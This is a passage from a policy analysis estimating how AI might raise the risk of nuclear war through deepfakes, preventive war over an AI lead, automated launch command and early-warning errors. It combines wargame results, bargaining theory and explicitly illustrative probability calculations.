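| Neither | 28% | 0 |

Vulnerability to cyberattack seems to have made players cautious, although many analysts had expected teams that feared an attack to strike before they lost the ability to do so. Some players said they held back because they doubted that their own weapons would work. The teams that used nuclear weapons were all confident that they could cripple the enemy's nuclear weapons, so their behaviour belongs under the pathway for weaker second-strike forces.

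The table is based on few teams. If the groups were of equal size, each had about 29 teams, and about nine teams in all used nuclear weapons. Finding no use among 29 teams is consistent with a true rate of nearly 10%. The game also concerned an attack that stops a state from launching. It did not include the cases that Guest describes, in which someone fakes an incoming strike or makes people doubt a screen that shows nothing.

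A less obvious result, which may matter more, is that many teams with a vulnerability tried to protect their ability to retaliate by handing launch authority to lower-ranking commanders or automatic systems. One team ordered its commanders to retaliate after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its command system. Under such orders, a third party could try to provoke a launch by making a cyberattack look like the rival's work, without faking a missile launch. An analyst who counts this risk under delegated command should not count it again here.

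Some networks are more exposed than others. Schneider (2026) argues that concentrating information processing or command in a few nodes can create incentives for deliberate escalation, while complexity and links to conventional systems make inadvertent or accidental nuclear use more likely. Estimates for this mechanism would therefore have to differ by country, even if every attacker had the same AI.

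### Detecting fakes

AI may also help to expose fakes, which would lower the added risk. But as with missile alarms, even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. As an invented example, suppose that 1 message in 100 is fake, and that software catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine messages. In 10,000 messages it would flag 90 fakes and 495 genuine ones, so 85% of the flagged messages would be genuine. Discarding them could be dangerous if one was a rival's assurance that a launch was only a test. A flag is more useful as a reason to call the supposed sender back, which works however convincing the fake is.

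For the public, speed matters at least as much as accuracy. A fact-checker quoted in the Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty* said that a month's worth of misinformation arrived within a few hours in May 2025. Television had already discussed the Chaudhry clip before anyone exposed it. Such fakes may also lead people to doubt genuine recordings. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), which examines Sudan's war, includes media that people merely perceive as fake, and notes that little research exists on public reactions in fragile states.

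### The evidence a better figure would need

Guest's 20% appears to be the only published number for this pathway, since Lin's scenarios and SIPRI's warning don't include probabilities. Guest's number is not implausible, because 0.13 points per crisis is a small effect, but we can't tell from the evidence whether the effect is 0.13 points, 0.01 or 1.

A count of crises between nuclear-armed states by type, which could be drawn from the crisis dataset, would improve the estimate of the first factor. Records of what leaders saw and how they checked it would help with the second. No published experiment appears to have shown officials a deepfake during a simulated nuclear crisis and measured how they responded. *The causes and consequences of public misperceptions* (Justwan, Baumgaertner and Berejikian, 2026) offers a model for studying the public. It randomly assigned Americans to see false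 Russian claims about the war in Ukraine, and fact-checks by US politicians, and asked which responses they supported. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* calls for governments and funders to pay for more experimental wargames on AI and nuclear decisions.

Such games would have to be large. In Schneider and colleagues' second scenario, 9% of games ended in nuclear use. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 220 teams that saw fakes and 220 that did not, nearly four times as many as took part. Even then, they could not detect an effect of a tenth of a percentage point. Experiments could more realistically measure the earlier steps, such as how often officials believe a fabricated message, how long they take to check it, and whether they raise the alert level in the meantime.

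## How likely is a preventive war over a rival's lead in AI?

Leaders who start a preventive war know that nobody has attacked them, unlike leaders who go to war because a fabricated message convinced them that an attack was under way. Nobody appears to have published a probability that a rival's progress in AI would frighten a nuclear-armed government into starting a preventive war. Several researchers have worked through the reasoning, though, and much of it comes from a single theory of why wars happen.

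### Why a state that is falling behind might fight

War is wasteful, so in almost every case some peaceful settlement should leave both sides better off than fighting. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon set out three reasons rational governments can still fail to reach one. They may hide their strength from each other, they may want something they cannot divide, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain. The argument that a rival's lead in AI could cause a preventive war is mostly about the third reason.

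Suppose, using invented numbers, that two states are in dispute over something worth 100 units, that a war would do 10 units of damage to each, and that the stronger state would win today 60% of the time. Fighting today is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to the stronger state and 40 − 10 = 30 to its rival, so both would prefer any deal that gives the stronger state between 50 and 70 units to war. Now suppose that the rival is about to make an advance in AI, after which the stronger state would win only 10% of the time. Fighting would then be worth 10 − 10 = 0 to the stronger state, so the rival could keep nearly everything. The rival would promise today to go on conceding 50 units, but it would have no reason to keep that promise once it was ahead. The stronger state knows this, so it may prefer to fight now, while fighting is still worth 50.

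Neither government in the example has misjudged anything. A large enough shift in power can cause a war even between states that know everything about each other, as Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out. (The second author appears to be the Guest who made the 30% estimate.)

If nuclear weapons raise the stronger state's losses from war from 10 units to 1,000, fighting today is worth 60 − 1,000 = −940, while giving up everything in dispute would leave it at zero. It has a reason to fight only if it expects the rival to do something about as bad as a nuclear war. Patell and Guest call this "trampling", where a state uses an overwhelming lead in AI to threaten another country's survival. They think a government that feared this might accept the risk of nuclear escalation to prevent it.

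Patell and Guest also ask whether the United States could credibly promise restraint to its adversaries. Governments usually keep public promises partly because breaking them damages their reputation. But the gains from exploiting an overwhelming lead might far outweigh that damage, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary. An aggressive government could also pretend to be restrained until it had the lead, and a sincere one could lose office or change its mind. They conclude that credible restraint is difficult if everyone is certain that the United States will get these capabilities, and more feasible if adversaries are unsure.

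### Cotton-Barratt's account of an AI takeoff

Owen Cotton-Barratt applied Fearon's theory to AI in his 2024 essay *AI takeoff and nuclear war*. By takeoff he means a period in which AI automates scientific research, and technology advances much faster than it does now. Today a state that breaks its word expects others to punish it later, and a state that starts a nuclear war expects retaliation. A state with a large enough lead might escape both. A rival that foresaw this could decide that its best option was to start a war first. The leading state might also attack if new weapons gave attackers such an advantage that it could not risk letting anyone catch up.

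Faster research would also give governments more to hide. A state might be unable to bargain with a secret advantage, because even a small demonstration could give its adversaries a chance to learn and respond. Cotton-Barratt also worries that war could start irrationally, if leaders misread a situation that nobody had experienced before or if national pride led them to reject a settlement that gave some of their powers to an international body.

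He gives no probability, but he suggests a way to think about the size of the effect. Someone who knew nothing about the details might consider a tenfold fall in the risk of nuclear war as likely as a tenfold rise. These possibilities do not cancel out, because if the baseline were 0.1% a year, equal chances of 0.01% and 1% would average about 0.5%, five times the baseline.

Cotton-Barratt recommends that states agree early on how to share the power that AI brings, because some governments would not settle for a share of the wealth alone. AI might also help governments negotiate or verify agreements, but he expects the danger to rise before they trust AI enough to use it for this.

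### Whether a lead would be decisive

Fearon himself doubts that AI would give a state such a lead over a nuclear power. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that before nuclear weapons, a state's safety depended on the size of its armed forces and economy relative to its enemies'. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and 7% of the United States', yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Even a country that AGI had made immensely rich could not safely conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

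To escape this, the leading state would need either a reliable disarming strike or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon expects neither, because nobody could rehearse a disarming strike, and a state that faced a perfect missile shield could smuggle small nuclear devices past it. If he is right, a state that is falling behind in AI does not drop from 50 units to zero in the example above, and has little reason to fight early.

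He compares wars between major powers before the nuclear age to wrestling matches, which depend on size, strength and skill, and crises between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. His reassurance might fail if a government believed its survival was at stake, because it would then accept a very high risk of nuclear war.

Leaders may not share Fearon's confidence, and Karl Mueller of RAND argues in the same collection that a mistaken fear of a disarming strike could be enough to motivate a preventive attack. Patell and Guest write that an adversary might doubt that AI can give any state a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use one to trample others. A government that gave each of these three claims a 67% probability, assuming the earlier ones were true, would put the probability of all three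 at about 30% (0.67³ ≈ 0.3).

Leaders may also not take superintelligence seriously enough to go to war over it. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, policymakers without concrete evidence of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Dismissing it would make them careless about AI escaping human control, but also less likely to start a preventive war. A government seems unlikely to attack a nuclear-armed rival to stop something that looks harmless. This reluctance may not last, since Patell and Guest expect national security officials to take the threat more seriously if AI keeps improving.

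### RAND's six hypotheses

In an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak of RAND examined six ways AI might cause a war. The last column below matches the six to this report's five pathways.

| Hypothesis | How AI might lead to war | Nearest pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in the balance of power | A state with new advantages sees an opportunity for aggression | Weaker second-strike forces, in part |
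| Preventive war | A state attacks to stop a rival from gaining a large advantage | Preventive war |
| Cheaper aggression | War costs fewer lives and less money, so leaders start one more readily | None |
| Upheaval at home | Leaders try to deflect economic and social frustration abroad | None |
| Accidents | AI takes a military action that nobody intended | Automated command |
| Distorted decisions | Software gives leaders wrong or very hawkish advice | Automated command |

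They conclude that none of the six is likely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders tend to manage crises, nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and institutions and human oversight limit the risk further. These are good reasons, but deterrence is a weaker one for preventive war than for the other five, because the attacker fears that deterrence is about to fail. "Unlikely" could also mean 0.1% or 3%, and on an assumed 10% baseline, 3% would be as large as Guest's total for all his pathways.

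Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examine this hypothesis more closely and find that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. A war to preserve a monopoly on AGI seems to them more likely than a war to prevent one, so the leading state would be the more likely attacker. One plausible reason is that the leading state already has the new capabilities, while a state that is behind would have to attack a rival that might be about to use them.

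Another version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, lists four variables that the pressure to attack depends on, which the newsletter Import AI quotes: the kind of power shift leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first state's advantage to last. Import AI points out that explaining the power of AI to policymakers could therefore make an attack more likely.

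### Deterrence by the threat of sabotage

Some analysts think the threat of attack could itself prevent war. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known proposal, mutually assured AI malfunction (MAIM), named after mutually assured destruction. Under this proposal, if any state made an aggressive bid to dominate AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. Each state would expect this, so none would try. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) replied in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*.

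*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes sabotage escalating from cyberattacks and the corruption of AI models to the destruction of data centres or the factories that supply their chips. The arrangement is stable only if each side can see what the other is building and can sabotage it.

Either ability could disappear. *Against racing to AGI* favours deterrence of this kind because both sides would slow down, but it warns that if AI projects become very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, missile strikes would be the only threat left and the situation would be dangerously unstable. The states with the most to protect have a strong reason to harden their projects in this way.

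Other critics object to the premise. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) treats the proposal as an example of hype about how military AI will affect deterrence. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay in a RAND newsletter, proposes replacing threats of preventive war with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. A country also has less reason to go to war over a rival's lead if it expects to survive that lead. RAND researchers have proposed a strategy called AGI Rideout, under which the United States would make its AI industry harder to cripple and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces.

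Patell and Guest note that writers disagree widely about how likely preventive conflict is, with Hendrycks et al. at the high extreme and Burdette et al. at the low one. Neither group gives a number that an analyst could use in an estimate.

### A chain of four steps

Four things have to happen for this pathway to end in nuclear war. The values below are assumptions and cover 30 years to match Guest's.

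| Step, given the steps before it | Assumed probability | Doubled |
|---|---|---|
| A government sees a rival's lead as decisive | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| There is a window in which an attack could stop the rival | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| The government attacks | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| The attack leads to nuclear war | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Product | 0.18% | 2.9% |

Doubling all four inputs multiplies the result by 16. Few people could say with confidence whether the chance that a government would see a lead as decisive is 0.3 or 0.6, and the same is true of the other three inputs. This pathway could therefore add a negligible amount of risk or nearly as much as the 3 percentage points from Guest's four pathways combined.

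The chance of an attack also depends on the chance that it turns nuclear. If a government considers nuclear war and trampling equally bad, and an attack would certainly stop the rival's project, the government would attack only if it thought being trampled was more likely than starting a nuclear war. With the assumed 0.3 chance of nuclear war, it would need to be more than 30% sure of being trampled. With a 0.6 chance, it would need to be more than 60% sure, so fewer governments would attack. If the attack had only an even chance of working, the threshold at 0.3 would rise from 30% to 0.3 / (1 − 0.7 × 0.5), or 46%. An analyst who doubles the chance of escalation should therefore lower the chance of an attack, so the true range is probably narrower than sixteenfold.

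"Attack" also covers very different acts. Missile strikes on a nuclear power's territory might well have a 30% chance of leading to nuclear war, but a computer virus that ruins a training run would not. Suppose sabotage is so easy that the chance of an attack is 0.5 instead of 0.1, and that nine attacks in ten are covert, with a 1% chance of leading to nuclear war, while the tenth is a missile strike with a 30% chance. The average chance of escalation is then 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 3.9%, and the overall probability is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.039, or 0.12%. This is lower than the earlier estimate, even though an attack is five times as likely. If hardened data centres ruled out everything but missiles, the chance of escalation would return to 30%, and the overall probability would depend on how many governments launched missiles instead of giving up on an attack.

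The best outside check is the 8% chance Metaculus forecasters gave to a third world war, nuclear or not, within five years of AGI. The 2.9% from the doubled chain would be more than a third of that, which seems high for one cause of war.

### What models and history can supply

Formal models describe the incentives more often than they estimate probabilities. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) models a race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if it could be sure that the other would too. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would race whatever the other did. If the race is a trust dilemma, better verification could be enough to stop it, and then neither state would get far enough ahead to be worth attacking.

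Verification could also postpone the danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the decision to deploy AGI as an investment that each state can delay. If the winner takes nearly everything, under some conditions both states deploy early even though they expect to lose by it. Verifying research slows the race while AGI is still in development, but causes instability at the end, when one state could break out of the agreement and rush to finish. Sharing enough of the prize removes the incentive to rush. The model contains no option to attack, but a government would be most tempted to use force during a rival's final rush.

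*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that the cumulative risks of misuse and loss of control could give states reason to cooperate against the spread of AGI. It does not estimate the probability of any step from a rival's lead in AI to preventive war.

The length of the window may matter as much as whether one exists. If the assumed 0.1 were the chance of attack in each year of an open window, a three-year window would give a 27% chance of attack (1 − 0.9³), and the probability of the whole chain would rise from 0.18% to 0.49%. Sarah Kreps argues in the collection on the AGI race that the greatest danger is a long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when states are unsure what their rivals can do. If so, a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, another contributor, thinks speed itself is the problem, because competitors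 in a hurry neglect safety and security.

The closest historical parallels are attacks on nuclear programmes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* mentions Allied sabotage of the German programme in the Second World War, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. Israel also bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. If about 25 countries have ever had a serious weapons programme (an assumed figure, since the count depends on the definition), these five make up one in five. Preventive attacks are therefore not rare, but they are hardly ever full-scale wars.

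But four of those five countries had no known nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and the attacks on North Korea were cyberattacks. The more relevant cases are those in which a stronger nuclear-armed state watched an enemy build its first bombs. The United States faced this with the Soviet Union, China and North Korea, and India faced it with Pakistan. None of the four led to a preventive war. The rule that Barrett and colleagues used for events that have never happened gives an average probability of 1 / (4 + 2), or 17%, that the next such case leads to one. With only four cases, that figure mostly reflects the rule's starting assumption that every probability is equally likely, so it cannot show that the assumed 0.1 is too low.

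AI projects may also be harder to attack than nuclear ones. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection as Kreps, explain that nuclear technology has visible facilities with few other uses, while military and civilian AI are often functionally identical. A government could bomb a data centre and still not know whether it had stopped the project. This suggests that a usable window for a preventive strike is less likely to exist, but a government that could not tell which data centre mattered might strike many.

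### Why Guest's total leaves most of this out

Guest assumes that nobody builds transformative AI, which rules out the scenario that Burdette and Demelash consider relatively more likely, a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI. That leaves only wars started by governments that wrongly expect AGI, and governments would probably make that mistake less often if AI progress had stalled.

If the chance that a government sees a lead as decisive is 0.05 in those futures instead of 0.3, the chain gives 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03%. That is one hundredth of the 3 percentage points that Guest's pathways add on the assumed baseline, so adding preventive war to his list would barely change his total. In futures with transformative AI, the same chain gives 0.18% or more, which belongs in the separate estimate that those futures need.

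## How do the pathways combine, and which judgments set the total?

An estimate of AI's total effect has to include wars that begin in very different ways, such as a preventive war over AI and a launch on a false alarm, without counting any war twice. The model by Baum and colleagues is a useful framework for this because they tried to list every important way a nuclear war could begin. They found 14, which they summarised in a formula with two branches, one for wars that a state starts knowingly and one for wars that start from a false belief.

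### Fourteen scenarios and sixty incidents

Six of the scenarios end in a deliberate first strike. They start with a conventional war that a nuclear state fights itself, a proxy war in which it supports another country, or a crisis without fighting. Each can escalate because a government wants it to, or even though neither side does. For example, if NATO and the Soviet Union had fought a conventional war, NATO forces hunting submarines in the Norwegian and Barents Seas might have unintentionally endangered Soviet nuclear forces, and Soviet leaders might have been tempted to use those forces before losing them. Baum and colleagues call this inadvertent escalation. It differs from inadvertent nuclear war as defined here because the state that fires first knows that nobody has attacked it with nuclear weapons.

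In the other eight scenarios, a state retaliates for a nuclear attack that no rival has made. Four begin with a real explosion, which may be unauthorised, the work of terrorists who built their own bomb, or an accident at home or abroad. The other four begin with a false alarm caused by a military exercise, a harmless event, a human error or a technical fault. In 1960, for instance, a new American radar system detected the rising moon and reported a Soviet missile attack with 99.9% certainty. Officers dismissed the warning partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

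To show how often such situations arise, Baum and colleagues collected 60 historical incidents. Sorting their list by type of scenario gives these counts:

| How the war would begin | Scenarios | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| A government chooses to escalate a war or crisis | 3 | 29 |
| A war or crisis escalates against both sides' wishes | 3 | 5 |
| A state misreads an explosion that was not an act of war | 4 | 11 |
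| A state believes a false alarm | 4 | 15 |

These counts don't measure relative probabilities. The list covers conventional wars more thoroughly than nuclear terrorism, and the United States more thoroughly than more secretive countries. Two scenarios have no incidents, which does not make them impossible. The list also gives equal weight to the Cuban missile crisis and to a 1990 study of using nuclear weapons against the Iraqi army, which the American defence secretary said he had ordered out of curiosity.

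Weighting each incident by how close it came to war would be better, but historians disagree about how close the incidents came. According to one account, the Soviet submarine officer Vasili Arkhipov prevented the launch of a nuclear torpedo near Cuba in 1962. The submarine's communications officer later said the crew had never been close to launching it intentionally.

### Where AI enters the scenarios

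The model has no scenario for AI and hardly needs one, because AI would mostly change the probabilities in scenarios that already exist.

| AI pathway | Scenarios it affects | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Early-warning errors | False alarms, especially from technical faults | How often alarms happen and how readily leaders believe them |
| Automated command | Nearly all | The chance of a launch once there is a threat or alarm |
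| Weaker second-strike forces | Escalation of wars and crises; false alarms if a state adopts launch on warning | The chance of a launch |
| False information | Escalation of crises; false alarms if someone fakes an attack | How often crises and alarms happen, and what leaders believe |
| Preventive war | Deliberate escalation of a war or crisis | How often a state feels seriously threatened |

Four of the five pathways can affect false alarms, so adding up their separate estimates can easily count the same war several times. Suppose a state fears for its submarines, adopts launch on warning, installs software to interpret its radar data, and launches in response to a fake attack that a hacker has planted. Four analysts, each estimating one pathway, could all include that war. To avoid this, an analyst can calculate the total probability of nuclear war twice, once with all of AI's effects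 and once with none. The difference is AI's contribution, and each war counts once however many pathways led to it.

Baum and colleagues have no scenario in which someone deliberately fakes an attack, although they say that others can easily extend the model. Lists of AI pathways mostly ignore the scenarios that begin with a terrorist bomb. Baum and colleagues cite one estimate of 3.4% a year for nuclear terrorism, which its author offered only as one reasonable possibility. If AI raised that rate by a tenth, and one such attack in 100 led to nuclear war (both figures are invented), the addition would be 0.034 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.0034% a year. That is about a thirtieth of the total for Guest's pathways, which is 0.1% a year on the assumed 10% baseline. Leaving out terrorism therefore probably makes little difference, unless a terrorist bomb is far more likely than 1 in 100 to set off a nuclear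 war.

### Adding the pathways together

The simplest way to combine pathways is to add their probabilities. This slightly overstates the total, because it counts twice any future in which two pathways would each have caused a war. If the pathways are independent, the chance that at least one causes a war is

P = 1 − (1 − P1) × (1 − P2) × (1 − P3) × (1 − P4)

Guest's four pathways add 1.35, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.15 percentage points on the assumed baseline, which sum to 3.00. The formula gives 1 − 0.9865 × 0.991 × 0.994 × 0.9985, or 2.97%. The difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in any of the four numbers, but it would matter for large risks. For example, five pathways with a 20% chance each add up to 100%, while the formula gives 67%.

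Treating the baseline as one more independent risk lowers the total from 13% to 12.7%, and AI's addition from 3.0 points to 2.7, because in a tenth of futures a war would have happened without AI.

The pathways may not be independent. If they tend to cause wars in the same futures, the chance of at least one war is lower than the formula gives. But that chance must lie between 1.35%, the probability for the largest pathway alone, and 3.00%, the sum for all the pathways. So if the probability for each pathway is sound, dependence between them can change AI's total by a factor of 2.2 at most.

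Dependence matters much more among the steps within a pathway than between pathways, because every step in a pathway has to happen. If three steps each have a 10% chance, the chance of all three happening is 0.1% if they are independent, but up to 10% if a severe crisis tends to cause them together.

### When one pathway makes another worse

Baum and colleagues name three influences that affect all 14 scenarios: tension between states, the norm against using nuclear weapons, and the reliability of weapons and warning systems. They picture each government as having an inclination to use nuclear weapons that rises and falls with events and has to cross a threshold before the government launches. AI might raise that inclination through a convincing fake, or lower the threshold through software that recommends a strike. Together, these effects could cause a launch that neither would cause alone.

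When pathways multiply each other's effects, there is no single correct way to divide the total risk among them. Suppose, using invented figures, that wars from false alarms have a baseline rate of 0.10% a year, that faulty AI raises the number of alarms by half, and that fear for second-strike forces doubles the chance that leaders act on one. The faulty AI alone would raise the rate to 0.15%, and the fear alone would raise it to 0.20%. Together they would raise it to 0.30%, an increase of 0.20 percentage points, although their separate effects add up to only 0.15. Removing only the faulty AI from the combined case would lower the rate by 0.10 points, and removing only the fear would lower it by 0.15, for a sum of 0.25.

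Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that states more confident in their second-strike forces are less likely to use AI in their nuclear systems in dangerous ways. A secure state gains little from extra speed and has much to lose from unreliable software, but a state that expects to lose its leaders or weapons in a first strike may accept the unreliability. He suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan would be more tempted by automation. He adds that such states may also be less willing to agree to keep humans in control of launches, so an agreement might not include the states where the danger is greatest.

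An invented example shows what this does to an estimate:

| | Confident in its second strike | Unsure of its second strike |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the time | 80% | 20% |
| Chance that the state has automated dangerously | 1% | 15% |
| Annual chance of war if it has | 0.1% | 1% |
| Contribution to the annual risk | 0.0008% | 0.03% |

The total is about 0.031% a year. Multiplying the averages, a 3.8% chance of dangerous automation and a 0.28% annual chance of war, gives 0.011%, about a third of the right answer. If the state were always confident in its second strike, the total would be only 0.001%. An analyst could therefore reasonably assign about 97% of the risk from automated command to either that pathway or weaker second-strike forces. Guest's shares of 45% for weaker second-strike forces and 30% for delegated launch may overlap in the same way.

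Some evidence supports the link. In the wargame by Schneider and colleagues, many teams with vulnerable command systems gave launch authority to lower-ranking commanders or automatic systems. Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons, such as the Poseidon torpedo, is also consistent with it, although Horowitz attributes that interest to Russia's conventional weakness and not to doubts about its second strike. He acknowledges that militaries have only begun to adopt AI and that there is too little evidence for even a weak empirical claim about its effect on nuclear stability.

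Reducing the risk from one pathway can also raise the risk from another. A government that came to rely on silos instead of submarines would have less to fear from better submarine detection but, as Guest noted, more reason to adopt launch on warning. Lowering the second-strike figure for such a state without raising the early-warning figure would make the estimate too optimistic.

### How uses of AI that lower the risk change the total

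AI could make nuclear war less likely overall even if all the harmful pathways are real. Horowitz lists several ways this might happen besides faster recognition of launches. Uncrewed submarines or bombers could stay out longer, which might make a small arsenal harder to destroy. Software might also replace tired or poorly trained people who make mistakes. Armed forces want their weapons to work, so they have reason to test software strictly and to avoid giving up control.

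Whether such uses could outweigh the harm depends on how much of the baseline risk they affect. The illustration below assumes that harmful uses of AI raise the rate of deliberate war from 0.25% to 0.33% a year. It also assumes that they raise the rate of wars from false alarms by a quarter, and that better warning software then halves that rate. The columns differ only in the baseline rate of wars from false alarms. The higher one, 0.90%, is the median from the fault tree by Barrett and colleagues.

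| | False-alarm baseline 0.10% a year | False-alarm baseline 0.90% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Total without AI | 0.35% | 1.15% |
| Total with harmful uses only | 0.46% | 1.46% |
| Total with harmful and helpful uses | 0.39% | 0.89% |
| Net relative risk | 1.12 | 0.78 |

The same software effects make war 12% more likely in the first column and 22% less likely in the second. Better software would have to cut false-alarm wars by 84% to bring the net effect to zero in the first column. That column is probably closer to the truth, because comparisons with Hellman's estimate and the expert survey suggest that the fault tree's median is too high. But whether AI raises or lowers the total depends on how much of the existing danger comes from false alarms, which an analyst has to estimate separately from any effect of AI.

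The balance could also change over time. According to Horowitz, users of a new technology often trust it too much at first, then too little after disappointments, and only later about as much as it deserves. Misplaced trust in warning software is most dangerous early on, while in the sceptical period the main danger is that officers ignore software that could have exposed a false alarm. A single relative risk for 30 years averages over all three periods.

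*Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* notes that analysts often do not know whether even familiar proposals, such as reducing nuclear arsenals, would have a net positive or negative effect.

### Applying a relative risk to the surveyed totals

A relative risk of 1.3 means that 23% of the risk is attributable to AI. In the expert survey by Williams and colleagues, that is 1.15 percentage points of the median expert's 5% estimate and 0.23 points of the median superforecaster's 1%. The table shows how AI's contribution changes with the relative risk and the total probability. Its totals of 1% and 18.5% are the 25th and 75th percentiles of the experts' answers.

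| Relative risk from AI | Points of a 1% total | Points of a 5% total | Points of an 18.5% total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 1.7 |
| 1.3 | 0.23 | 1.15 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 9.3 |

Raising the relative risk from 1.1 to 2 multiplies AI's contribution by 5.5, while raising the total probability of nuclear war from 1% to 18.5% multiplies it by 18.5. Most of the range therefore comes from disagreement about nuclear war in general, which learning more about AI would not remove.

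These figures assume that respondents had already included AI in their forecasts. If they had left it out entirely, a relative risk of 1.3 would add 0.3 × 5%, or 1.5 percentage points, instead of accounting for 1.15 of the 5. The assumption matters more at higher relative risks. At 2, AI would add 5 points instead of accounting for 2.5. Respondents answered in 2024 and could not have foreseen every later system, so they may well have included only part of AI's effect. The right figure for a given relative risk could therefore be anywhere between the two.

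The table also applies Guest's relative risk of 1.3, which concerns any nuclear war in a world without transformative AI, to a survey about catastrophes that kill more than 10 million people. This assumes that wars caused by AI would be as deadly as other nuclear wars. If they were only half as likely as other nuclear wars to kill more than 10 million people, the relative risk for a catastrophe would be 1.15, and AI's part of the 5% would fall from 1.15 percentage points to 0.65.

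### The judgments that matter most

In a top-down estimate such as Guest's, the pathways' shares have no effect on the total. If Guest swapped the 45% share for second-strike forces with the 5% share for autonomous weapons, AI would still add 3 points to the 10% baseline. Arguments about whether submarines can hide would change only the shares. The total depends only on the baseline and the judgment that AI raises it by 30%.

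An estimate built from the bottom up has the opposite property, because every input can change the total. Automated command, weaker second-strike forces and false information have mostly taken the same form here, the number of crises multiplied by the extra chance that a crisis turns nuclear because of AI. They can therefore share one term:

added rate = crises per year × (extra chance from AI advice + from fear for second-strike forces + from false information) + change in false-alarm wars + preventive wars

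For illustration, suppose there are 0.05 serious crises a year and each of the three crisis pathways adds 0.5 percentage points to the chance that a crisis turns nuclear. Together they contribute 0.05 × 1.5%, or 0.075% a year. Suppose also that AI raises a false-alarm baseline of 0.2% a year by a tenth, which adds 0.02%, and that preventive war adds 0.18% over 30 years, or 0.006% a year. The total is 0.10% a year, about the same as Guest's. The next table changes one input at a time.

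| Input | Range tried | AI's total effect, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Serious crises per year | 0.02 to 0.15 | 0.06% to 0.25% |
| Combined extra chance that a crisis turns nuclear | 0.15 to 15 points | 0.03% to 0.78% |
| AI's effect on false-alarm wars | Halves them to adds half | −0.02% to 0.18% |
| Preventive war over 30 years | 0.03% to 2.9% | 0.10% to 0.19% |

The extra chance of nuclear war that AI adds per crisis affects the total most. At the top of its range, AI would add about 21 percentage points over 30 years. This input also has the least evidence behind it. Its range is deliberately wide, a factor of ten in each direction, and none of the surveys, wargames or experiments described so far would justify a much narrower one. Crisis rates have at least some historical record, and the ends of their range come from Hellman's figures for the United States and Russia and from the count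 of crises between India and Pakistan. Only the effect on false alarms can make the total negative.

All three pathways depend on the same crisis rate, so an error in it shifts their estimates in the same direction, whereas independent errors would partly cancel in the sum. An analyst who reports a separate range for each pathway and assumes that the errors cancel will therefore make the total look more certain than it is.

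### The case for and against giving numbers

The Carnegie Endowment's pilot study provides the strongest evidence against giving numbers. In 2024, Carnegie held three workshops on crises between the United States and North Korea, Russia and China, with 36 nuclear experts, country specialists and skilled forecasters. Each participant read four short scenarios set in 2029, in which 25 people had just died, and estimated the chance of escalation through five thresholds: 100 more deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, nuclear use in the region by the adversary, nuclear use by the United States, and a nuclear strike on an American state.

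For one China scenario, participants' estimates of the chance of reaching the last threshold, a strike on an American state, differed by 20 orders of magnitude. If the crisis happened once every second, one participant's figures implied an average wait of 11 seconds before such a strike, while another's implied more than 2,000 times the age of the universe. The gap is partly due to the number of steps, because differences at each step multiply. With a 10% chance at each of five steps, the chance of passing all five is 1 in 100,000, and with a 1% chance at each step it is 1 in 10 billion. The answers varied so much that no statistical test could show that one kind of crisis was more dangerous than another.

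Participants also disagreed about how a war would happen. The model allowed 16 routes to a strike on an American state, and on average each participant put a 70–75% probability on a single route. Yet in every scenario, at least five different routes were ranked most likely by someone in the group. That should lower confidence in any one person's division of the risk among pathways, including Guest's.

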